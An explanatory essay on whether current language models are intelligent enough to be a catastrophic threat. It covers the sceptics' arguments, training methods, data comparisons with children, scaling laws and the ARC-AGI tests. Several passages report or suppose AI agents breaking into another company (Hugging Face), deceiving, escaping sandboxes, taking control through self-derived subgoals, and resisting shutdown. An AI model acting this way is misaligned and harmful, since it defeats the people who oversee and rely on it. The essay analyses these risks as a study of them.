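# Whether current large language models are intelligent enough to be a catastrophic threat

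## The claim and its terms

A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. Researchers have argued for years over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and in autumn 2026 the argument reached a wide public. That July, OpenAI's software agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. An essay in Prospect recounts that in September a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to self-improving superintelligence.

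Many scientists say that today's models hold a great deal of data but have little intelligence, and that something with little intelligence cannot threaten civilisation. Some of them add that a future system able to improve itself could be a threat.

In ERR News' *AI professor*, Meelis Kull, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu in Estonia, says the threat to civilisation from today's AI capabilities is "close to zero". He expects the danger later, when AI systems improve their own code and a superintelligence may emerge. He defines a superintelligence as a system vastly more intelligent than people in every respect. Such a system could cause harm without a malicious owner. If engineers asked it to stop global warming and failed to set the limits exactly, it might shut down every oil platform in the world and much of the economy.

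Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the neural-network research behind today's AI, is more dismissive. He said in Seoul on 12 October that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that a machine takeover is science fiction. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reports his view that, outside mathematics and software development, the systems only replay knowledge people have already accumulated. He also expects AI to develop gradually, in many fields, so no all-powerful system could appear overnight. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he gave another reason during the same visit, which is that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

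Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper Libération, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. He also rejected every step of the reasoning he attributes to his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton: that we know how the brain works, that we can reproduce it in silicon and copy it as often as we like, and that pooling what the copies learn would give a kind of exponential growth.

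Hinton thinks an AI given a harmless task may derive its own subgoals and take control away from people because that helps it get things done (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats the July break-in as a warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a swarm of more capable agents with the same disregard for what people wanted could have done catastrophic damage. Both sides have a financial interest. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November valued the stakes of Amodei and his six co-founders at nearly $150 billion, according to a Reuters calculation in *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026). LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which is developing a rival technology.

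### The argument in steps

None of the three sceptics sets out the whole argument in one place. Combining their remarks gives something like this:

1. The abilities of language models come from the volume of their data.
2. Volume of data is not intelligence.
3. A catastrophe needs intelligence.
4. So current language models cannot cause a catastrophe.
5. A future system that improved itself might.

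LeCun makes most of steps 1 and 2 in his remark about replaying human knowledge, and steps 3 and 4 with the phrase "not smart enough". Kull asserts steps 4 and 5. Jordan would probably reject step 5 as more science fiction, and it also fits poorly with LeCun's belief in gradual progress. So the sceptics disagree about the future, and evidence that AI systems have begun to improve AI systems would challenge Kull's position in a different way from Jordan's.

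Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), gave a more careful academic version of roughly steps 1 to 4 in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He classed the chatbots of mid-2023, such as GPT-4, as "closed-scope" systems, which can do a subset of the tasks for which the internet contains examples but cannot apply what they have learned to quite different situations. He argued that users mistake this scope for generality because it is wide compared with any one person's mind. Much of what people now do, and describe on the internet, is work that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago, and Goertzel doubts that a closed-scope system could develop new kinds of work in that way. He concluded that such models need quite different policies from AI closer to human level, though he expected particular capabilities to have advanced by the time anyone read the paper.

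LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is broader than it may sound, because breaking into computers and much of the research that produces new AI models are both software work. If the systems do more than replay human knowledge there, then steps 1 and 2 are weakest in the fields where some of the more worrying scenarios begin.

Step 4 rests on the inference "not intelligent, so not dangerous". This is false as a general rule, since a virus has no intelligence and can kill millions. A defender can answer that a virus spreads by itself, whereas a language model only produces text, which somebody or something else has to turn into harm. But a person could do that. The Prospect essay treats talk of extinction as a distraction, yet it grants that malign actors could wreak havoc by using AI to disrupt essential internet services. It adds that AI might even help them build bioweapons, though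 its author suspects that this would be hard in practice.

Hinton gives a reason to doubt that danger rises steadily with intelligence. In a hypothetical case that Ma relates, people ask an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best method is to get rid of the people. A really smart one works out that they wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live better, and that their own removal was not part of the plan. The example separates competence at getting things done from understanding of what people want, and the bad outcome needs a lot of the former and little of the latter. It is less damaging to the sceptics than it looks, because an agent that could actually get rid of everybody would have to be formidable in other ways. (Hinton does not think greater intelligence makes us safe, either: a system much smarter than people might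 simply take charge.)

The other inference to test is "not now, so not soon". It is not one of the five steps, but the contrast between today's models and a future self-improving one makes it easy to draw. Listeners can also easily hear "close to zero" as a forecast, though Kull did not offer it as one. In describing his concern, the ERR News article notes that people's part in training models is already shrinking steadily. The Prospect essay reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent. Both he and Kull could be right, because Kull's figure covers present capabilities and Hubinger's covers ten years of new models.

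Recent history is also a reason not to assume that if models aren't a catastrophic threat now, they won't be one soon. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to act coherently as agents and incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Three years later, his company and its competitors were dealing with all of these. He also says that progress has become drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI has become better at building the next generation of AI. Amodei has a stake in how AI progress is perceived, but if he is even partly right, the process described in step 5 happens by degrees and has already started. That is less extreme than the runaway improvement the statistician I. J. Good imagined in 1965, but it is still a cause for concern.

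### How developers make a language model

A neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. In a language model, the input is text. A program splits the text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and the network computes a probability for every token that might come next.

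Pre-training, the first stage, uses a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. At each point in a passage, the training program takes the probability p that the network assigned to the actual next token and calculates the error as −log p. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one hundredth. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

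After the words "The capital of Estonia is", an untrained network spreads its probability over its entire vocabulary, while a trained one puts nearly all of it on "Tallinn", which is recall. But no collection of text contains every possible sum, so a network that has learned a procedure for addition will predict arithmetic better than one that has only stored examples. Sceptics and their opponents disagree, among other things, about how much of a model's ability is stored text and how much is procedure of this kind, and the training method alone does not settle the question.

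A model that has only been pre-trained does little more than continue text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. This training can also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. In Seoul, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers. This is a reasonable argument about safeguards, but it is needed only if the model has something dangerous to withhold.

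The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which AI companies have used heavily since about 2024. The model makes many attempts at a problem, writing out its working as it goes, and a program or another checker tests the results. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a programming task and three pass the tests. The training program adjusts the weights to make the token sequences in those three more probable and those in the failures less probable. Over many problems, the model learns to produce longer, more careful working and to go back over its mistakes. The new information comes from the checker's results on the model's own attempts, so nobody has to write out solutions for it to copy.

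Step 1 therefore describes pre-training better than it describes the whole training process. Some researchers reply that reinforcement learning mostly picks out solutions the pre-trained model could already have produced occasionally, so the data remains the ultimate source. That may be true of many tasks, but it becomes harder to maintain as the problems get further from the training text. It is probably no coincidence that LeCun's two exceptions, mathematics and software, are the fields in which a machine can most easily check an answer.

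A model by itself only writes text. To turn it into an agent, developers run it in a loop with tools. A person sets a goal, such as finding out why a company's website has become slow. The model writes a command to list the server's recent errors. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the output to the text the model is working from. The model then reads the output and writes the next command. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it, which can take thousands of steps. Several agents can work at once and send each other messages. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout, but it can still learn a new task from instructions or examples in the text it is working from, which researchers call in-context learning.

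Part of Kull's case for calm is that everyday chatbots wait for a person's instructions before they search the web. An agent needs a person only to set the goal. Kull knows this and discusses the break-in at Hugging Face in the same interview, but a reader who pictures a chat window will think "close to zero" is more obvious than it is.

### Two senses of intelligence

LeCun has often used the example of a teenager who learns to drive in a matter of hours. Driving software may need recordings from millions of kilometres of road. If both end up driving equally well wherever they are tested, their results are equal, but the teenager needed far less practice and will probably also be quicker to learn to ride a motorcycle or steer a boat.

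Intelligence can mean performance, which is how well a system does a wide range of tasks, however it came to do them. It can also mean learning efficiency, which is how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. Neither is the correct definition. Goertzel mentions a survey that collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, and says AGI has no agreed definition either. His own emphasis on carrying knowledge over to unfamiliar situations is close to learning efficiency, since a system that needs little new experience copes better with what its training left out. The usual industry definitions of AGI are about performance. They require a system to do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person, or at least any task that somebody can measure and grade. The Prospect essay objects that such a selection of tasks is arbitrary as an account of human intelligence,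 which seems a fair objection about psychology. But the right list of tasks may still be a reasonable guide to danger.

This distinction exposes a weakness in the five steps. Step 2, that volume of data is not intelligence, is most convincing when intelligence means learning efficiency, because a system that needs an internet's worth of text to become competent is a slow learner by human standards. Step 3, that a catastrophe needs intelligence, is most convincing when intelligence means performance, because a cyberattack does the same damage however many examples the attacker needed to learn from. If each step holds only in its own sense of the word, the conclusion that current models cannot cause a catastrophe does not follow from them.

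The sceptic can repair the argument by adding the premise that poor learning efficiency limits performance on the tasks that causing a catastrophe would require. This is plausible, because nobody has taken over a country's infrastructure with software agents, so the training data contains no example to follow, and the people under attack would change their defences during it. A system that does well only on familiar kinds of task would sooner or later get stuck. Experiments can test whether late-2026 models do get stuck on unfamiliar problems, how soon, and whether practice on checkable tasks has helped them past that point, and much of the dispute depends on the results.

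### Catastrophe, misuse and loss of control

A catastrophic threat is a real possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control, with extinction as the extreme case. People in this debate often switch between the extreme case and lesser ones. Kull was speaking of a threat to civilisation and all of humanity, and LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and no worry about extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. A person could agree with both men and still expect millions of deaths from some smaller disaster. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be an enormous crime, but it would not meet the definition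 unless hospitals and power grids also failed or the hijackers kept control.

"Real possibility" is deliberately vague, because nobody has a sound method for calculating the probability. In Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, Hinton illustrates that even a low probability can matter by saying that no one would get on a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

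Misuse is harm that a person intends and a model helps to cause. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against its operators' wishes and that nobody can stop in time. Amodei (2026) draws much the same distinction in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that whether people can misuse a system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Whether people lose control of it, he argues, depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong.

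Amodei and LeCun are closer on this point than their language suggests. LeCun told Forlini that the July break-in and similar incidents were "totally preventable", and blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed computing environments meant to contain the agents. Amodei also thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. They differ over whether companies will make those choices at the present speed, and over how much the systems will soon be able to do when companies fail to. LeCun's defence here does not depend on the systems being unintelligent, since a flawed sandbox is a problem only if the agent inside can find the flaw.

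The claim that a catastrophe needs intelligence also implies different requirements for the model in misuse and in loss of control. In misuse, a person supplies the purpose and can also supply judgement and practical skill, so the model need only add what that person lacks. A model that escapes control has no accomplice to make up for its weaknesses and has to keep operating while competent people try to shut it down, so it would need to be considerably more capable.

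## How much data a child and a language model learn from

In steps 1 and 2 of their argument, the sceptics claim that language models get their abilities from the volume of their data, and that volume of data is not intelligence. People usually support these steps by comparing a model with a child. One comparison is that a model reads far more words than any child hears, so it must be a poor learner. The other, which LeCun has made since at least 2024, is that a four-year-old has taken in at least as many bytes through its eyes as the largest models have read, so text must be a poor source to learn from. Both sets of numbers are roughly right, but it is hard to defend both criticisms in full.

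### Words heard and words read

The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. A child in a home with little talk may hear a tenth of that. Frank estimates that a 20-year-old who reads a lot may have heard or read about 400 million words. He puts the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 500 billion tokens, and cites a leak that put the figure for another company's model at 3.6 trillion.

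At three quarters of a word per token, 3.6 trillion tokens are 2.7 trillion words. That is 45,000 times what the first five-year-old has heard and 450,000 times what the second has. The gap has probably grown since. *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025) puts it at a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000, and sometimes as much as a million.

Language models learn from so much more text than a child hears that different assumptions about the child barely matter. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, supposes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, every day for four years. Even this unrealistically high estimate comes to only 105 million words. The essay argues from this gap that language models are not generally intelligent, because a general intelligence would learn more efficiently. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer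 scientist, also used the models' inefficiency to play down the danger in *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, an article for The Conversation in June 2023.

Frank adds that even a child who has heard little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. When Frank wrote, a network trained on only as many words as a child hears could at best produce incoherent continuations, and it showed no in-context learning. François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of puzzles for AI, defines intelligence roughly as learning efficiency. By that definition, this is strong evidence against the models being intelligent.

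### Why children need fewer words

Frank considers three explanations for the difference, which could all be true. Evolution may have prepared the brain before the child hears anything. Children also see and touch the things that people talk about. And adults speak to them in simple sentences and include them in the conversation. He also suspects that some of the difference comes from unequal tests, since psychologists give children easy tasks with plenty of help, while developers give models hard ones.

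People who think the comparison is unfair tend to cite evolution as the main reason. They argue that a network starts from random weights, so pre-training has to replace hundreds of millions of years of evolution as well as a childhood. This argument has some merit, but the size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. That is far too little to hold a library of facts, though it could hold a wiring plan, a set of drives and an efficient learning rule. If that is what people inherit, they really are better learners, and evolution only explains why.

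Researchers disagree about how much built-in help children need to learn language. Scientific American reports that a basic model learned to match words to images from only 61 hours of naturalistic footage and sound, without the special assumptions about words that some theorists attribute to infants. Matching words to pictures is a small part of what a four-year-old does with language, so this result only slightly weakens the case for inborn knowledge.

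A fairer comparison might be how many examples an adult and a trained model each need to learn an unfamiliar notation or a new piece of software, since both have already learned a great deal. A trained model can often do this from a page of instructions in its prompt, though its earlier training took thousands of times more words than the adult's.

Researchers have tried to close the gap through the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on 10 million or 100 million words. Ordinary training sets contain more than a trillion. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares the small sets with what a child hears up to the age of 13. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first round, reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words, though the tests focused heavily on grammar. Many entrants tried ordering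 the texts from simple to difficult, as in a child's upbringing, but they mostly gained little from it, and changes to the network's design worked better.

In the 2024 round, the organisers found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher, so a team can partly make up for having less text by using more computation on it. They also ran a track that combined text with images, but no entry in it beat their own baseline models. This is weak evidence against the theory that sight is what makes children efficient learners.

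Small models remain much weaker at working out what a speaker means. In one study in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025), models trained on fewer than 100 million tokens did this better than those trained on fewer than 10 million, but worse than children or large language models. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained on human-sized amounts of text are still important for the study of language. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a multilingual track to the competition, now in its fourth round. A child's supply of words seems to be enough for a network to learn a good deal of grammar, but nobody has yet shown that it is enough for general competence.

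### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun (2024) concluded in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides from Harvard, that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than a language model, measured in bytes. He has since changed some of the inputs to this comparison. The later version appears in an interview by Gamble in *AI for the Real World* and in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a report of a talk he gave in Paris in 2026.

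| | March 2024 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| The same in seconds | 57.6 million | 57.6 million |
| Fibres in the two optic nerves | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| Bytes by eye in four years | 1.15 × 10^15 | 1.15 × 10^14 |
| Bytes of text for the model | 2 × 10^13 | about 10^14 |
| Years a person would need to read the text | 170,000 | 400,000 |
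| Child's bytes divided by model's | about 58 | about 1.2 |

The child's total is the product of the seconds, the fibres and the bytes per fibre. The model's total in 2024 was 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each. At LeCun's rate of 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person reads 43.8 million words a year and would need about 171,000 years to read 7.5 trillion words.

The later version has about five times as many bytes of text. At the same reading speed, a person could read some 23 trillion tokens in 400,000 years, so a total of 10^14 bytes implies about four bytes per token, which is reasonable for English stored as ordinary characters. The figure for the flow through the eye is ten times smaller, which looks like a correction. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checks the 2024 numbers, cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits per second for each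 eye. Two eyes would then carry about 2 megabytes per second, as in the later version, rather than the 20 LeCun had assumed.

The "50 times" figure is therefore out of date, and LeCun himself was using the version with roughly equal totals in 2026. (The headline of The Next Web's report has the child seeing more, but the article gives about the same amount.) Roughly equal totals are much less striking than 50 to 1, but LeCun can still say that all the text a person could read in 400,000 years contains no more data than four years of looking around.

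An obvious reply is that most of what a child sees is repetition. A kitchen looks much the same from one day to the next, and nearly the same from one second to the next. A streaming service can send a high-definition film in well under a hundredth of the bytes of the raw pictures, because each frame resembles the last. That ratio does not apply to LeCun's totals, because the retina has already removed some of the redundancy before the signal reaches the optic nerve. Text also compresses, though less. It is unclear whether the child or the language model would have had more information after compression. LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but thinks it is still full of information about how the world works.

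Children blind from birth are a more serious problem for LeCun's argument. They receive none of the bytes in the table, yet they learn to talk and reason, and grow up about as capable as other people except where sight itself matters. The two auditory nerves have around 60,000 fibres between them, so at one byte per fibre per second a child takes in about 3.5 × 10^12 bytes by ear in four years, roughly a thirtieth of the visual total. LeCun could answer that touch and movement also teach a child about objects, and that a blind child can drop a cup and hear it break. This is a fair answer, but the child's advantage would then come from acting on the world and finding out what happens, and we can learn little about that by counting the bytes that pass through the eye.

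### Can text teach a model of the world?

LeCun's larger claim is that a language model can't learn how the world works from text. He means that it can't build a world model, which is a system that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. A person or machine with such a model can predict the results of a plan before acting on it. He argues in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that language has too low a bandwidth to build a world model from, because most of our knowledge comes from observing and handling things. A carpenter, for example, can imagine how two pieces of wood will fit together without using words.

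LeCun also has a technical explanation for why prediction works so much better with text than with video. A vocabulary is finite, so a network can give a probability to every possible next token. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the alternative LeCun is working on, in which a network learns a simplified description of a scene that leaves out the unpredictable details, and makes its predictions in those simplified terms. It might predict that a dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash, without trying to predict where each droplet will land.

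Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed. People have spent thousands of years noticing which facts about the world are worth writing down, so a byte of text may contain far more useful information than a byte of video. LeCun replied that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality could be simulated. This concession seems important because an agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is acting in an environment and observing the result. That environment is a computer, which is the right one for breaking into other computers.

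LeCun's list of language models' weaknesses has changed in a way that fits this. The Harvard slides list mathematics, planning and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators as things language models are not good for. By October 2026 he was making an exception for mathematics and software, but physical tasks have stayed on the list. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he warns that it might be dangerous for agents to act without being able to predict the outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with step 4, because the danger here comes from a lack of understanding.

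The two comparisons with a child also conflict. The claim that a model is a poor learner assumes it has had far more data than a child, while the claim that it is ignorant assumes it has had no more. A sceptic can reconcile them by saying that the model has had a great deal of text but hardly any experience of physical things, which may well be true. But then a network that learned law and programming from text alone looks like a better learner than it does from the word count.

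### What more text buys

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind measured what a model gains from more text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model in the same paper:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

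L is the average prediction error per token, the −log p of pre-training. N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite text, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error added because the network is too small, and the third is the error added because it was trained on too little text.

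Hoffmann's team published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI later recovered data points from a chart in the paper and found that these values fitted the points badly. Their fit, in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), was E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected coefficients, its error is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Doubling the text multiplies the last term by 2^−0.3658, or 0.776, lowering it to 0.0584 and the total to 1.9571. So a further 1.4 trillion tokens reduce the error by 0.017, less than 1 per cent. The geometric average probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 14.1 per cent. The original coefficients give a reduction in error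 of 0.029. Each further doubling takes twice as much new text as the one before and reduces the error by only about three quarters as much.

The formula also gives a rough test of another explanation for children's efficiency, that the brain is a bigger network. LeCun has compared the number of parameters (weights) in the largest language models with the number of synapses in a cat's brain, and the human brain has far more synapses. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) cautions that a synapse is much more complicated than a parameter. Under the formula, an infinitely large network, for which the second term vanishes, would still need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's error, a seventh of the text Chinchilla used. That is around 140 billion words, more than 2,000 times what Frank's more talked-to five-year-old has heard. This calculation applies the formula far outside the range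 of models it came from, so it is only modest evidence, but it suggests that people learn by a better method and that size is a minor part of the explanation.

A lower prediction error also does not necessarily mean more intelligence. In a mathematics textbook of 100,000 tokens, 500 might be digits in the answers to exercises. A model that guesses would give each correct digit a probability of 0.1, while one that can do the sums might give it 0.9. The second model's error would be lower by 2.2 on each of those tokens, but by only 0.011 on average over the whole book. Another model might gain the same 0.011 by memorising the names in the bibliography. The small improvement from doubling the text could therefore reflect an important new skill or nothing of interest, and only tests of particular abilities can show which.

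Researchers disagreed about the value of more data long before ChatGPT. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, then all at Google, argued that in tasks such as translation, simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on probabilistic and causal reasoning, took the opposite view in *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, and called data "profoundly dumb". For example, if a table of patients shows that those who took a drug recovered faster, having ten times as many rows would not show whether the drug helped or whether healthier people were more likely to take it. Finding out requires an experiment or some prior knowledge of causes.

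The success of language models strongly supports Halevy and his colleagues on language tasks. Pearl's point still holds for bare observations, but text contains much more than those. Medical journals report experiments, for example, and doctors explain why they think a drug works. A model can learn about causes second-hand from such text, as most people do. An agent can also run small experiments, such as changing a line of code to see whether a bug goes away.

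### When human text runs short

If each doubling brings a smaller improvement, developers also need ever more text, and the amount people have written is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that, on current trends, training sets would become about as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They thought progress might continue if developers generated artificial data, transferred learning from fields with plentiful data, or found ways for models to learn more from the same text.

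Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had by then left it, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pre-training in its current form would end because there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel, and he expected agents, synthetic data and more computation at answer time to take the place of pre-training.

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people in March 2025. Some 76 per cent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that LeCun's doubts about scale are common among researchers, but weaker evidence about danger, because a system can fall short of AGI and still do a lot of harm. The survey also came at the very start of the shift to reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether respondents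 counted that as a current approach.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, measured the effect of the new method unusually cleanly. The company's researchers took a model that had finished pre-training and gave it reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. When the researchers took the most common of the model's many answers to each question, the score reached 86.7 per cent. Neither gain came from more pre-training text. The first came from practice and the second entirely from computing at answer time, although these causes overlap because practice had also taught the model to write out much longer working.

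*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University, tested the sceptics' reply that the ability was in the pre-trained model all along. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that the training had mostly made the models more reliable. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks in *ProRL* (2025), and it solved some problems on which the original had failed at every attempt. The result may therefore depend on how long the training lasts.

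Nobody outside the companies can say precisely how much each cause contributed to the gains in the leading models of 2026, because the companies keep most details of their training secret. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that it is unclear whether models have become much more efficient learners over the last few years. It attributes their improvement mainly to developers feeding them more and better data and using more computation to produce that data. This gives the sceptics some support if intelligence means learning efficiency.

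Whether it also supports step 1 depends on what counts as data. If "data" means human text, step 1 has become less accurate since 2024, at least in mathematics and programming. If it also includes a model's own attempts and the checker's results on them, step 1 may still be true, but it no longer supports LeCun's remark about replaying accumulated knowledge. A chess program that learned by playing against itself also gets its strength from data in this wider sense, but few people would say it replays human games.

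LeCun told Manyika that a "pure" language model does no search, and that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are no longer pure. He also granted that a computer can check programs and proofs automatically, but said that developers more often need a person to judge whether an answer is good. In other fields, developers have to pay experts to write or rate answers, and the experts can never cover every unusual question. When the model meets a question they missed, it may fail on something very basic. Step 1 is still close to the truth in those fields, which include much practical work in the physical world.

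## The ARC-AGI puzzles, a test of learning rather than knowledge

The most careful defence of step 2, that volume of data is not intelligence, is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), written at Google three years before ChatGPT. It argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill for a machine with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score then mostly reflects the data and knowledge the developers supplied, and is poor evidence of how the system would cope with anything else.

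Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people, so it is easy to overlook that the same may not be true of machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have had a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn law instead. A chess program may have become just as strong by a method that is useless for anything else. Chollet concluded that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence in a machine is the ability to learn new skills across a broad range of tasks.

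### Skill per unit of knowledge and practice

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. Leaving out an average over different possible courses of practice, his formula is:

I = average over tasks of [V × S × G / (P + E)]

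V is the value we place on the task, and S is the skill the system reaches. P is the relevant knowledge the system had before it began, and E is the relevant new information it gained from practice. G, the generalisation difficulty, is how much the system must add to what it knew and to the simplest solution of the practice examples.

Chollet measures P, E and G by the length of computer programs. P, for instance, is the share of the shortest successful program that the system's starting state already supplies. He illustrates the idea behind G with points on a line. If −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true, the simplest rule is "true above zero". That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 labelled true. If the rule had worked, G would have been zero and the system would have earned no credit for passing.

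Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with G = 0.6, both starting with P = 0.2. The first needs E = 0.1 of practice and the second needs E = 0.8. Their ratios, G/(P + E), are 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.6/1.0 = 0.6, so the first counts as more than three times as intelligent on this task. A learner that started with most of the answer would also have a low ratio, because P would be large and G small.

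Nobody can calculate this for a real system, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet also did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that, which seems right.

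### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's practical test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now usually called ARC-AGI-1. It had 1,000 grid puzzles, of which he kept 200 private. Each puzzle gives an average of 3.3 example pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the input into the output in every pair, and the solver has to apply it to a new input and get every cell right. The puzzles rely on ideas that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, and need no language or general knowledge.

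In one of his puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A miniature version, with 2 for red, 1 for blue and 0 for an empty cell, could look like this:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 1 |
| Example 2 | 2 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 2 1 0 |
| Example 3 | 0 1 0 0 2 | 0 1 2 0 0 |
| Test | 2 2 0 0 0 1 | ? |

After example 1, a solver might guess that red moves three cells to the right. Example 2 rules that out, because red moves only two cells. Red might instead move right until something blocks it, but in example 3 it moves left. The remaining obvious rule is that red moves towards blue and stops on contact. The test input has two red cells side by side. A person sees them as a single object, slides them together and answers 0 0 0 2 2 1. None of the examples shows how to treat a pair, so the solver must already have the idea of an object.

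ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. A person needs on average about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. More than 400 untrained people helped check that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were solvable.

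ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The foundation tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but does not explain the controls or what counts as winning. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to press a key to see what moves, find out what the guards do, guess the goal and plan a route. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

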